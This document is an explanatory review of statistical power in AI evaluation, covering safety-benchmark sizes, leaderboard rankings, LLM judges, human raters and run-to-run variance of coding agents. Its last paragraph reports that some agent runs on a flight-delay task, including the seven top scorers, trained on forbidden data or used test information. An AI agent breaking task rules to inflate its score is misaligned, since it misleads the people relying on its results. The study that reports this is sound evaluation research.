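Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, simulated this comparison for eight evaluation suites. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7% for HarmBench (400), two of the most widely cited suites of harmful requests. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. When failures were more common, with a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites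 had enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

These figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rate of unsafe answers. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the figures do not show which suite is better. The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent, but many suites contain variations on the same few templates, which lowers power further.

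However, Kaur treats the two models' results as independent, although both models usually answer the same prompts. In the best case, where the new version fails only on prompts that the old version also failed, a paired test would need about 1,600 prompts for 80% power. SafetyBench would then be large enough, but AdvBench would still have only about a third of the prompts needed.

Comparing two models is harder than checking one. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of unsafe answers on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A test suite with too little power to detect an improvement may therefore still show that a model meets a modest standard, such as a rate below 1%. Such a suite provides little evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no unsafe answers to 520 prompts.

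Published results can be just as imprecise. The model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Kaur calculated a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate. If a later model gave two or eight harmful responses to the same number of prompts, that would therefore be little evidence of a change.

### Rankings that more tasks do not fix

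Some rankings are unreliable for a reason that a larger test set cannot remove. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards that rank models by their average over many tasks or datasets. They covered language, speech, images, video, tables of data and time series. Oh took the top 20 models on each (14 on two of them), compared every pair, and checked three things that readers may expect when a paper calls a model "state of the art":

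- **Size:** the average lead is more than 0.2 standard deviations of the lead across tasks.
- **Consistency:** the leading model wins on more than 60% of tasks.
- **Stability:** reversing the order takes the removal of more than 20% of the tasks.

About 52% of the 1,702 comparisons failed at least one check. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects, to 75% on a time-series leaderboard. It was below half on four of the ten leaderboards, including both for language models. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models.

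These thresholds are lenient, but a pair has to pass all three checks, and two equally good models would usually fail. The 52% therefore includes both nearly tied pairs and pairs where one model is better on average but not on most tasks.

Oh then tested whether more tasks would help, using random selections of 7 to 57 MMLU subjects. The failure rates hardly changed. This is consistent with the power calculations, where more items always help, because the two measure different things. Adding tasks makes the estimate of an average lead more precise, but it does not increase the lead relative to its variation across tasks or the share of tasks the leading model wins.

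Suppose that model A's lead over model B varies across tasks in a bell curve and averages exactly 0.2 standard deviations. With 57 tasks, a test would have about 33% power to detect the lead. With 196 tasks it would have 80%, and with 1,000 it would almost never miss it. However many tasks there are, A would win on only about 58% of them, and removing the tenth of tasks where A does best would erase nearly all of its lead.

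Oh's results contain both problems. On the time-series leaderboard with the highest failure rate, 65% of the differences were statistically significant across its 72 datasets, so at least 40% of the pairs were significant and also failed a check, which low power cannot explain. On a speech-recognition leaderboard with only eight datasets, 9% of the differences were significant, and more datasets would probably help identify the better model.

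Oh concludes that the solution is to report accurately what the results show, rather than to build larger benchmarks. This is right for claims that one model is better on all kinds of tasks. But a claim about average performance on a given kind of task still needs enough tasks to support it.

#### Differences between harnesses

Agent rankings are similarly limited as rankings of the underlying language models, because scores also depend on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine harnesses ran it. That range of about 30 percentage points is more than three times the spread among the top thirty agents.

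Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far this limits rankings. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models would be:

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × harness) / number of harnesses)

The second variance measures how much the benefit of a particular harness differs between models. If it equals the first, and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 however many tasks there are. In the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues analysed, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Adding harnesses would reduce this uncertainty. As with Oh's checks, the problem depends on the kind of claim, because rankings of complete systems, each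 a model with its harness, had a reliability of at least 0.935 on the same data.

### Where small test sets are enough

That high reliability came from benchmarks with only 33 to 307 tasks. Small test sets rank systems well when the systems' true scores are far apart. If two systems disagree on 40% of 100 tasks and one is truly 30 percentage points better, the difference will be significant more than 99% of the time, and the worse system will almost never score higher.

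Several studies have shown that a subset of a benchmark's tasks can largely reproduce its ranking. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across eight benchmarks, the best ways of choosing a subset ordered, on average, at least 90% of agent pairs the same way as the full benchmark, even for agents with an unfamiliar harness. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), random subsets of 40 tasks correctly ordered about 94% of the pairs among 25 systems.

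These results are good evidence that a small test can separate strong systems from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it can separate close competitors. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of Ndzomga's benchmarks, had 101 agents and so 5,050 pairs. A ranking based on a subset of tasks could swap 50 separate pairs of adjacent agents and still order 99% of all pairs correctly. The full benchmark also includes the subset's tasks, so some of the same chance variation affects both rankings and makes them look more alike.

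SWE-bench test sets can separate some groups of systems but not others. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points, and Dong and colleagues divided them into three significantly different groups. By September 2026, they found only one group on the same 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues also tested an older and larger version with 2,294 tasks, on which 24 systems scored from 0.2% to 52.6%. Of the 23 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 14 differed significantly, with a median gap of 1.8 points. On a smaller version with 299 tasks, 30 systems were spread over 21 points, and no neighbours differed significantly.

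A finer score can also make a small test set sufficient. ALE-Bench has only 40 programming contests, but Dong and colleagues could divide the top ten models into three groups using the contest scores. When they counted only whether each model beat the median human, all ten tied, because the best models did so on nearly every problem. The finer score did not help on every benchmark they tried, and it helped most where the pass mark had become too easy.

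Small test sets can detect claimed gains mainly when researchers compare systems from different generations or study a large change in method. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports a gain of 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that was significant with only 89 tasks. The claimed gains on RTE, one of the GLUE tasks, were about three times the minimum detectable effect. On SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues could distinguish ten real systems spaced 5.7 points apart. Entries submitted to that benchmark between 2023 and 2025 solved from 2 to 396 of the 500 tasks.

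A test set can be large enough to settle one comparison but not another. *VeriContest* (2026) compares models on 1,006 programming problems that require a proof that the program is correct. GPT-5.5 was better than Claude Opus 4.7 at writing formal specifications (p < 10⁻⁵⁰), and a far smaller set would have shown this. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly at writing the proofs (p = 0.45), and *VeriContest* notes that this does not mean the two models are equally good.

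## Comparisons scored by human raters or LLM judges

Many tasks, such as summarizing a text or giving advice, have no answer key, so researchers ask people or another language model, called an LLM judge, to rate the outputs. Raters disagree with each other, which adds noise that a larger test set does not remove.

Suppose one rater scores two chatbots on the same 100 questions. If the rater is strict, both chatbots lose about the same number of points and the gap between them stays the same. But if the rater likes long answers and one chatbot writes longer ones, its lead partly reflects that preference. Scoring another 10,000 questions would measure the lead more precisely, but the preference would still affect it. Only adding raters with different preferences would average out the effect.

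The noise in a system's average score, compared with other systems that the same raters scored on the same items, is:

error variance = σ²(system × item)/items + σ²(system × rater)/raters + σ²(rest)/(items × raters)

The first term measures how much a system's relative performance varies from item to item. The second measures how much raters differ in which systems they prefer, and adding items does not reduce it. The standard error of the difference between two systems is √(2 × error variance).

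Psychologists have a similar problem when they sample both people and the material those people respond to. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that conventional power calculations for such studies ignore the variation between materials. Evaluations of language models often have the opposite problem, because they account for the sampling of questions but not of raters.

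### Three raters and a hundred texts

To estimate what differences human evaluations could detect, Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. In each, people had rated a new system and the best existing one on a scale. Raters saw 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in 18%. The most common design had three ratings per item.

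Calculating power also requires knowing how much raters differ, which the papers rarely reported. Card and colleagues estimated it from several large datasets with many ratings per item. They then simulated experiments in which texts varied in quality, and raters varied in generosity and in how strongly they preferred one system. With the variation found in most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with unusually consistent raters, the design could not reliably detect a difference of 0.05 unless ten or more people rated each item.

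These figures describe one conference in 2019, but later work suggests similar problems. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. It also reports that most papers treat the steps on a rating scale as equally far apart, which lowers power further. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures.

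### What one LLM judge can detect

LLM judges have replaced human raters in much of this work because they are cheap. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how small a difference they can detect. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) three times on a scale from 0 to 5, for about 350,000 judgments. The questions came from three sets of open-ended questions, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a fourth set that Anand built by keeping questions on which systems' scores differed widely.

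With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions, two systems had to differ by at least 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, to be significantly different. Anand calls this the minimum detectable difference, but it is 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be 0.59 to 1.77 points.

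The next table gives minimum detectable effects on MT-Bench, in points, calculated with the 2.8 rule from Anand's variance estimates.

| Judges | 30 questions | 80 questions (all of MT-Bench) | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Two judges with 30 questions can detect about as much as one judge with unlimited questions.

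Published improvements are usually smaller than this. Anand extracted the main claimed improvement from papers that used LLM judges and converted 60 of these improvements to a common 0–5 scale. The median was 0.28 points. Seventeen were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17, and all 17 were below 0.54, the smallest gap that would be significant with one judge and 80 questions. The evidence on the other 43 is weaker because most came from benchmarks that Anand had not measured. Applying the limits from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard would make between 60% and 73% of all 60 improvements too small to be significant, which Anand treats as an upper bound.

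The MT-Bench result may also overstate the problem. Anand's estimate of how much judges' preferences differ comes from 14 different models, whereas many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. Two versions of one model probably write in similar styles, so a judge's preferences would affect both scores in much the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared two small models before and after further training. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

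### How the choice of judges and the scoring method change the result

A judge's taste also limits the reliability of a benchmark's ranking, the measure that Hardy and colleagues applied to harnesses. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability is:

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

Adding questions cannot raise reliability above this ceiling. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a usable measurement, and no question set reached it with all nine judges. But the nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge that ran through a different provider. Anand added these three to study how judges differ, and treats the result from the other six as the main one.

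| Question set | Ceiling for one judge, all nine | Ceiling for one judge, six current ones | Judges needed for 0.8, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8, six current ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions, with each judge scoring every answer three times.

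The concern about judged benchmarks is therefore much weaker for a researcher who uses good current judges, but it still applies to small improvements. If the six judges differ from the nine only in how much they disagree, the smallest significant gap on MT-Bench's 80 questions falls from 0.54 to about 0.39 points, which is still more than twice the median claimed gain.

The scoring instructions matter too. Anand had used the same general instructions for every question set. When the judges were instead given MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per judgment.

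#### Asking which answer is better

Many benchmarks use pairwise scoring, in which the judge chooses between two answers. Anand tested this with 12 systems, four judges and 24 questions, comparing each system with the same baseline model. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, or to between 0.954 and 0.974 without the oldest models. Judges agree far more on which of two answers is better than on what score an answer deserves.

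Pairwise scoring is also biased by the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. The 8.6-point advantage is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Showing every pair in both orders averages this bias out, but only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for order.

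Even when each pair of answers is judged in both orders, small improvements are hard to confirm. With one judge and 500 questions, two systems' win rates have to differ by about 10 points to be significant. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, 37 of the 53 published improvements (70%) were too small to reach significance. The study's own variances suggest that the main cause is disagreement between judges, although Anand blames the limited number of questions. At 500 questions, this disagreement accounts for more than 80% of the error variance, so unlimited questions would lower the threshold only to about 9 points, while a second judge would lower it to 7.5. These estimates are rough because they come from only four judges and 11 systems.

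The high ceiling is compatible with this because win rates in the test ranged from 10% to 87%. One judge can easily rank systems that far apart, but a claimed gain of 7 points is harder to verify.

### Significance tests that leave out the judge

The usual significance test accounts only for noise from the questions. With a single judge, a significant result can therefore reflect that judge's taste rather than a difference in quality, and adding questions makes this more likely. Suppose two systems are equally good on average across judges, and one judge scores both on MT-Bench questions. With Anand's nine-judge variances, this test would give a significant difference about 20% of the time with 30 questions, 36% with 80 and 77% with 1,000.

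Anand argues that the problem is low power rather than false positives, because the usual test gave only 2.5% false positives on pairs of samples from the same system. But a judge's taste doesn't favor either sample in such a pair, so this check leaves out the noise from differences in taste between judges. A fairer check would compare different systems that are equally good, though identifying such systems would take many judges.

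*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern with real judgments. Three judges, each with five wordings of the instructions, assessed 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the true result. With 100 pairs, a 95% confidence interval from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 pairs it contained the true result only 78% of the time.

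In two other applications, rating the safety of model answers and the political leaning of texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. A study planned for 80% power with a standard error that is 53% too small has about 26% power, and one planned with a standard error that is 70% too small has about 13%.

These figures do not apply directly to comparisons between two systems. In the safety application, three judges assessed 141 answers, and differences in the judges' overall strictness were the largest source of noise (44% of the variance). Strictness cancels out when the same judge scores both systems, but it matters when researchers compare a score with one from a different judge or with a fixed standard, such as a rule that 95% of answers must be safe.

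In Messing's projections, adding judges reduced the standard error more than any other single change. Three judges with three wordings each would cut it by 49% at nine times the cost. Within the original budget, replacing some questions with extra judges would cut it by only 9%. Questions matter most when scoring uses an answer key instead of a judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

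### What a panel of judges can fix

Using human raters does not avoid the problem. Anand reanalysed SummEval, in which three experts and five crowd workers (people recruited online) had rated summaries from 16 systems, and compared them with LLM judges. The variation in raters' tastes, relative to the differences between systems, sets a ceiling of about 0.89 to 0.93 for one LLM judge, 0.75 for one expert and 0.60 for one crowd worker. Replacing LLM judges with the same number of people would therefore make small differences harder to detect. The comparison covers one aspect of one older summarisation task, and Anand notes that it probably makes the LLM judges look better than they are.

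Judges can be consistent and still disagree with experts. Going from one judge and 10 texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised reliability on SummEval from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges picked out the experts' top three systems 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

LLM judges also make many of the same mistakes as one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel's accuracy would have been 22 percentage points higher.

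This is consistent with Anand's finding that averaging several judges reduces their disagreement almost exactly as the formula predicts, because the formula measures only disagreement. If every judge overrates long answers, the judges agree with each other, and their shared error looks like a real difference between systems. A larger panel therefore makes it more likely that another panel would reach the same result, but it does much less to make the result correct.

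### A null result from three judges

Studies of the judges themselves have the same sampling problem. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions but keeps the meaning. For factuality, each judge decided whether 250 statements were true. It answered under two wordings of the instructions and repeated each one, so that its ordinary inconsistency could be subtracted.

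An earlier version of the study used three judges, all from Anthropic, and reported that rewording had no meaningful effect on factuality. The current version, which uses 24 judges, withdraws this claim. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on average, and only four judges had drops of less than 2 points, which the study treats as negligible.

The three original judges are not representative of the full set. In the current data they lose between 3.0 and 4.4 points, while all 24 judges lose between 1.2 and 14. Similar results from three related models are closer to one repeated observation than to three independent ones, so they are weaker evidence than they can appear. Three unrelated judges would also have been too few. With an average loss of 5.7 points and the variation the team found between judges, a t-test on three randomly chosen judges would have had only about 30%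 power.

The 24 judges are not fully independent either, because they come from eight companies. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, the loss was still significantly larger than 2 points on factuality and on coherence, where judges rate summaries from 1 to 5 and the average loss was 18.1 points. The average loss was 4.5 points for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage, and neither was significantly larger than 2 points. They do not conclude that rewording is harmless on these two tasks, because many of the individual estimates are imprecise.

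The researchers go too far in calling 36 of their 87 individual results uninformative on the grounds that the estimated loss was smaller than that result's minimum detectable effect. By their own criterion, 68 of the 87 results were significant, so at least 17 of those 36 were significant.

### What papers report about their judges

Readers can rarely make these calculations for a published comparison. Anand randomly sampled 320 of 628 preprints posted between 2024 and 2026, and 227 of the sampled papers reported a comparison scored by an LLM judge. A language model recorded what each paper disclosed and had to quote the relevant passage.

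| Information in the paper | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91% |
| Number of evaluation items | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Exact version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 20% |
| Control of the order of answers | 16% |

A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 88% of the time. Agreement was almost perfect on whether the evaluation was repeated. It was weaker on whether a paper gave the judge's exact version, which the person coded as true of 73% of papers and the model 53%. Estimates of how many papers report uncertainty ranged from 46% to 67%.

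About a third of the papers in the audit lack the minimum needed to check their conclusions, since only 146 of the 227 gave both the judge's name and the number of items. The audit does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong.

Even repeated judgments can be misleading if a paper does not explain how they were obtained. When Anand first asked the LLM judges to score the same answers again, 99.8% of the repeats were identical, character for character, because the service was returning stored responses. This made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

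## Variation between repeated runs of the same system

A machine-learning system rarely gets the same score twice, even on the same tasks with the same settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of ten runs of one coding agent can be 6 points apart. Researchers often claim improvements of 2 or 3 points on such benchmarks, so readers need to know how much the old system's score varies between runs.

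### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation between runs comes from training. A neural network starts with random weights and usually sees its training examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so training the same network with a different seed produces a somewhat different model. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, chance also affects which actions the system tries and therefore what it learns from.

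A trained language model's answers to the same prompt can vary between runs. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which in theory gives the same answer every time.

Even without random sampling, a model's answers can differ between runs. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order changes because servers process several users' requests in batches. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a calculation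 can be repeatable at one batch size and still give a different result at another. In tests without random sampling, summarised in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested the batching explanation by having a model answer the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature 0. With 64 requests running at once, 16 answers changed between right and wrong, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time. Batching was therefore the main cause, and other customers' requests on the same server may explain some of the remaining changes.

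Small early differences between runs of an AI agent can lead to different outcomes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes a model that tried twice at temperature 0 to fix the same problem in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. Then one run searched for the relevant code in a single file, put the fix in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. For one agent in the study, the median position at which two runs first differed was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, both very early in the run.

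### Earlier studies of repeated training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A valid test on a random split would give a p-value that low only about once in 600 tries, so the split may have been unusual, or the test may have treated successive measurements from one run as independent. Even so, the two averages looked like results from different algorithms. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

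Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 video games, where most published results came from three or five runs. They then drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see how much a published score could have differed. Reliable median scores required 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a true improvement of 25% needed about 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% needed about 100. Their analysis also suggested that one published ranking of two algorithms was the wrong way round.

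Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five more conventional tasks, such as classifying images and film reviews. They varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. The choice of data for training and testing caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as the initial weights. Repeating training with new initial weights alone was therefore a poor substitute for repeating the whole experiment. Even on the task where it worked best, many such repeats were only as informative as two complete repetitions.

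They also simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements, a power of about 25%. Averaging 50 runs but still requiring a gain as large as the typical published one missed about 90% of them. That threshold stayed fixed as the averages became more precise, so the extra runs did not make small gains easier to detect.

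The 2.8 rule assumes a bell curve, which does not always fit repeated training runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks, and only about 32% of the results were consistent with a bell curve. On one task, about 30% of runs failed completely, and these fell outside the usual summary range of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. Scores averaged over hundreds of separate tasks follow a bell curve much more closely, so the rule is safer for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

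### Ten runs of each coding agent

The largest study of run-to-run variation in coding agents is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The researchers combined three language models with two harnesses and ran each combination at its developers' recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Each of the twelve configurations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

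The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 points for the most consistent configuration and 6.0 for the least. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

| Model and harness | Average score, usual temperature | Standard deviation, usual temperature | Standard deviation, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |
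| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation for any combination. The results do not show that it increases variation, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is imprecise. The true value could be from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

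The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points comes from the extremes of ten runs, and two randomly chosen runs are usually closer together. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average. They differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time.

Whether a system solves a given task can depend on chance. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

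#### How many runs a comparison needs

The 2.8 rule works for runs as it does for developers. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, 80% power requires:

runs of each system = 2 × (2.8 × σ / gain)²

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power requires 9 runs of each system (2 × 2.1² = 8.8), and detecting a 1-point gain requires 36 (2 × 4.2² = 35.3). With one run of each system, the smallest gain detectable at that power is 5.9 points.

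Detecting a 1-point gain would take 8 runs at the lowest standard deviation in the study and 51 at the highest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore warns against treating the 2.2 to 6.0 range as universal and advises teams to measure the spread in their own tests.

A few runs give only a rough measure of that spread. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and update 32 web applications, includes three runs of each of several commercial models. The standard deviation of the scores, which run from 0 to 1, was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for two other models. Three runs of each are too few to establish that Fable 5 is more consistent, because the standard deviations of two equally consistent models would differ at least sixfold about 5% of the time, and the chance is higher for the most extreme pair among several models. The results do support the conclusion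 in *EvoWeb* that a gap of 0.001 between two of the models was within the noise.

### Separating question noise from answer noise

The nine-run figure holds only for these 500 tasks, because repeated runs reveal the noise in a system's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. Wang offers a way to predict the answer noise without repeating anything. It assumes that a model reliably solves some questions, reliably fails others, and is uncertain about relatively few in between. Under a simple version of this assumption, the standard deviation of a system's score between runs is:

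√(p(1 − p) / (2 × number of questions))

where p is the average score. For a system that solves 35% of 500 tasks, this gives 1.5 points. Across the twelve coding-agent configurations, it predicts between 1.2 and 1.5 points, close to the measured values given how imprecise those are. For a system that solves half of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it predicts 3.7 points.

How much noise comes from the questions and how much from the answers depends on how similar the systems are. For two models in training that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved version), Wang found that the standard error from questions on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of that from answers. Between different finished models, on a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, it was usually less than half of that from answers. This table shows the smallest true gain detectable with 80% power on 500 tasks, calculated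 from those two ratios, when each system's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

| Runs of each system | On these 500 tasks | On tasks of this kind, closely related systems | On tasks of this kind, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 36 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |

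The last column is rough because the ratio for different models comes from mathematics problems and may not apply to coding tasks. Still, repeated runs are most useful to researchers who modify their own system. These researchers can detect gains of about 1 or 2 points, and the result should carry over to similar tasks. Extra runs soon stop helping when a study compares two unrelated models.

Wang compared two models in training. With one answer per question from each, the better model led by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging answers from five successive checkpoints of each model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

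Some benchmarks now require repeated attempts. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five per task. With 89 tasks and scores near 50%, five runs of each system can detect a gap of about 6.6 points on those tasks. For different models and tasks of this kind in general, the detectable gap could be about 10 points. Wang criticises the benchmark's developers for basing their confidence intervals only on random variation in answers, which makes the intervals too narrow for conclusions beyond those 89 tasks.

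Researchers can also estimate answer noise much more accurately from the results for individual questions than from a handful of total scores. With five runs on 100 questions that a model answers correctly half the time, the variance of the estimate is about 500 times smaller. The method assumes that chance affects each answer separately, so it does not work for training seeds, where one unlucky training run can lower the score on every question.

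### One task, 584 runs

A team that uses a coding agent on its own project often has one task rather than a benchmark of 500. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this case by running agents 584 times on a single machine-learning task. The agents had to improve working code that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the resulting program would rank a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. The starting code scored 0.7148.

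The main experiment combined three harnesses with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing was 0.0107. Repeating the same pairing therefore changed the score about as much as switching to another one.

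Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three runs of one pairing with three runs of another that used the same model. The pairing with the lower average over all its valid runs had the higher three-run average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. For the closest pairs, even about 50 runs did not settle which pairing was truly weaker. The smallest gap was 0.0015, with a standard error of about 0.0023.

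This table puts the flight task and SWE-bench Verified on the same scale.

| Comparison | Gap, in run-to-run standard deviations | Runs of each for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified | 1.3 | 9 |
| Larger against smaller language model, flight task | 0.9 | 21 |
| 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified | 0.7 | 36 |
| Best against worst harness with GLM-5.3, flight task | 0.6 | 39 |
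| Best against worst harness with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, flight task | 0.5 | 66 |
| Best against worst harness with GLM-5.3 Flash, flight task | 0.4 | 113 |

These figures for the flight task are probably too low for comparing two harnesses chosen in advance, because they are based on the gaps observed in the study. Each harness gap is the widest of three, so chance has probably inflated it.

The larger language model was better on average, by more than seven standard errors. But if each model were run only once, the smaller one would still do better 28% of the time.

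#### Choosing a result and ranking agents

Running an agent three times, rejecting any run that broke the rules and keeping the program that scored best on a separate evaluation set improved the median result by 0.0081 over a single run. Ten runs improved it by 0.0136. The gain from three runs was almost as large as the whole spread between the six pairings.

Variation between runs helps when the goal is to find the best program, but ranking agents requires averaging over it. The score of the best program is a poor guide to the agent's average performance. Once the team has chosen a program, its quality is fixed, and retraining it from scratch changed the score by only about 0.0002.

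This policy depends on scoring each attempt accurately. The evaluation set had 100,000 flights, and it ranked the programs from one pairing in almost exactly the same order as the hidden flights did. A team that can judge an attempt only by a quick code review would choose less well. Checking for rule-breaking also matters, because 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment, including the seven with the highest scores, trained on forbidden data or used information from the flights they were supposed to predict.

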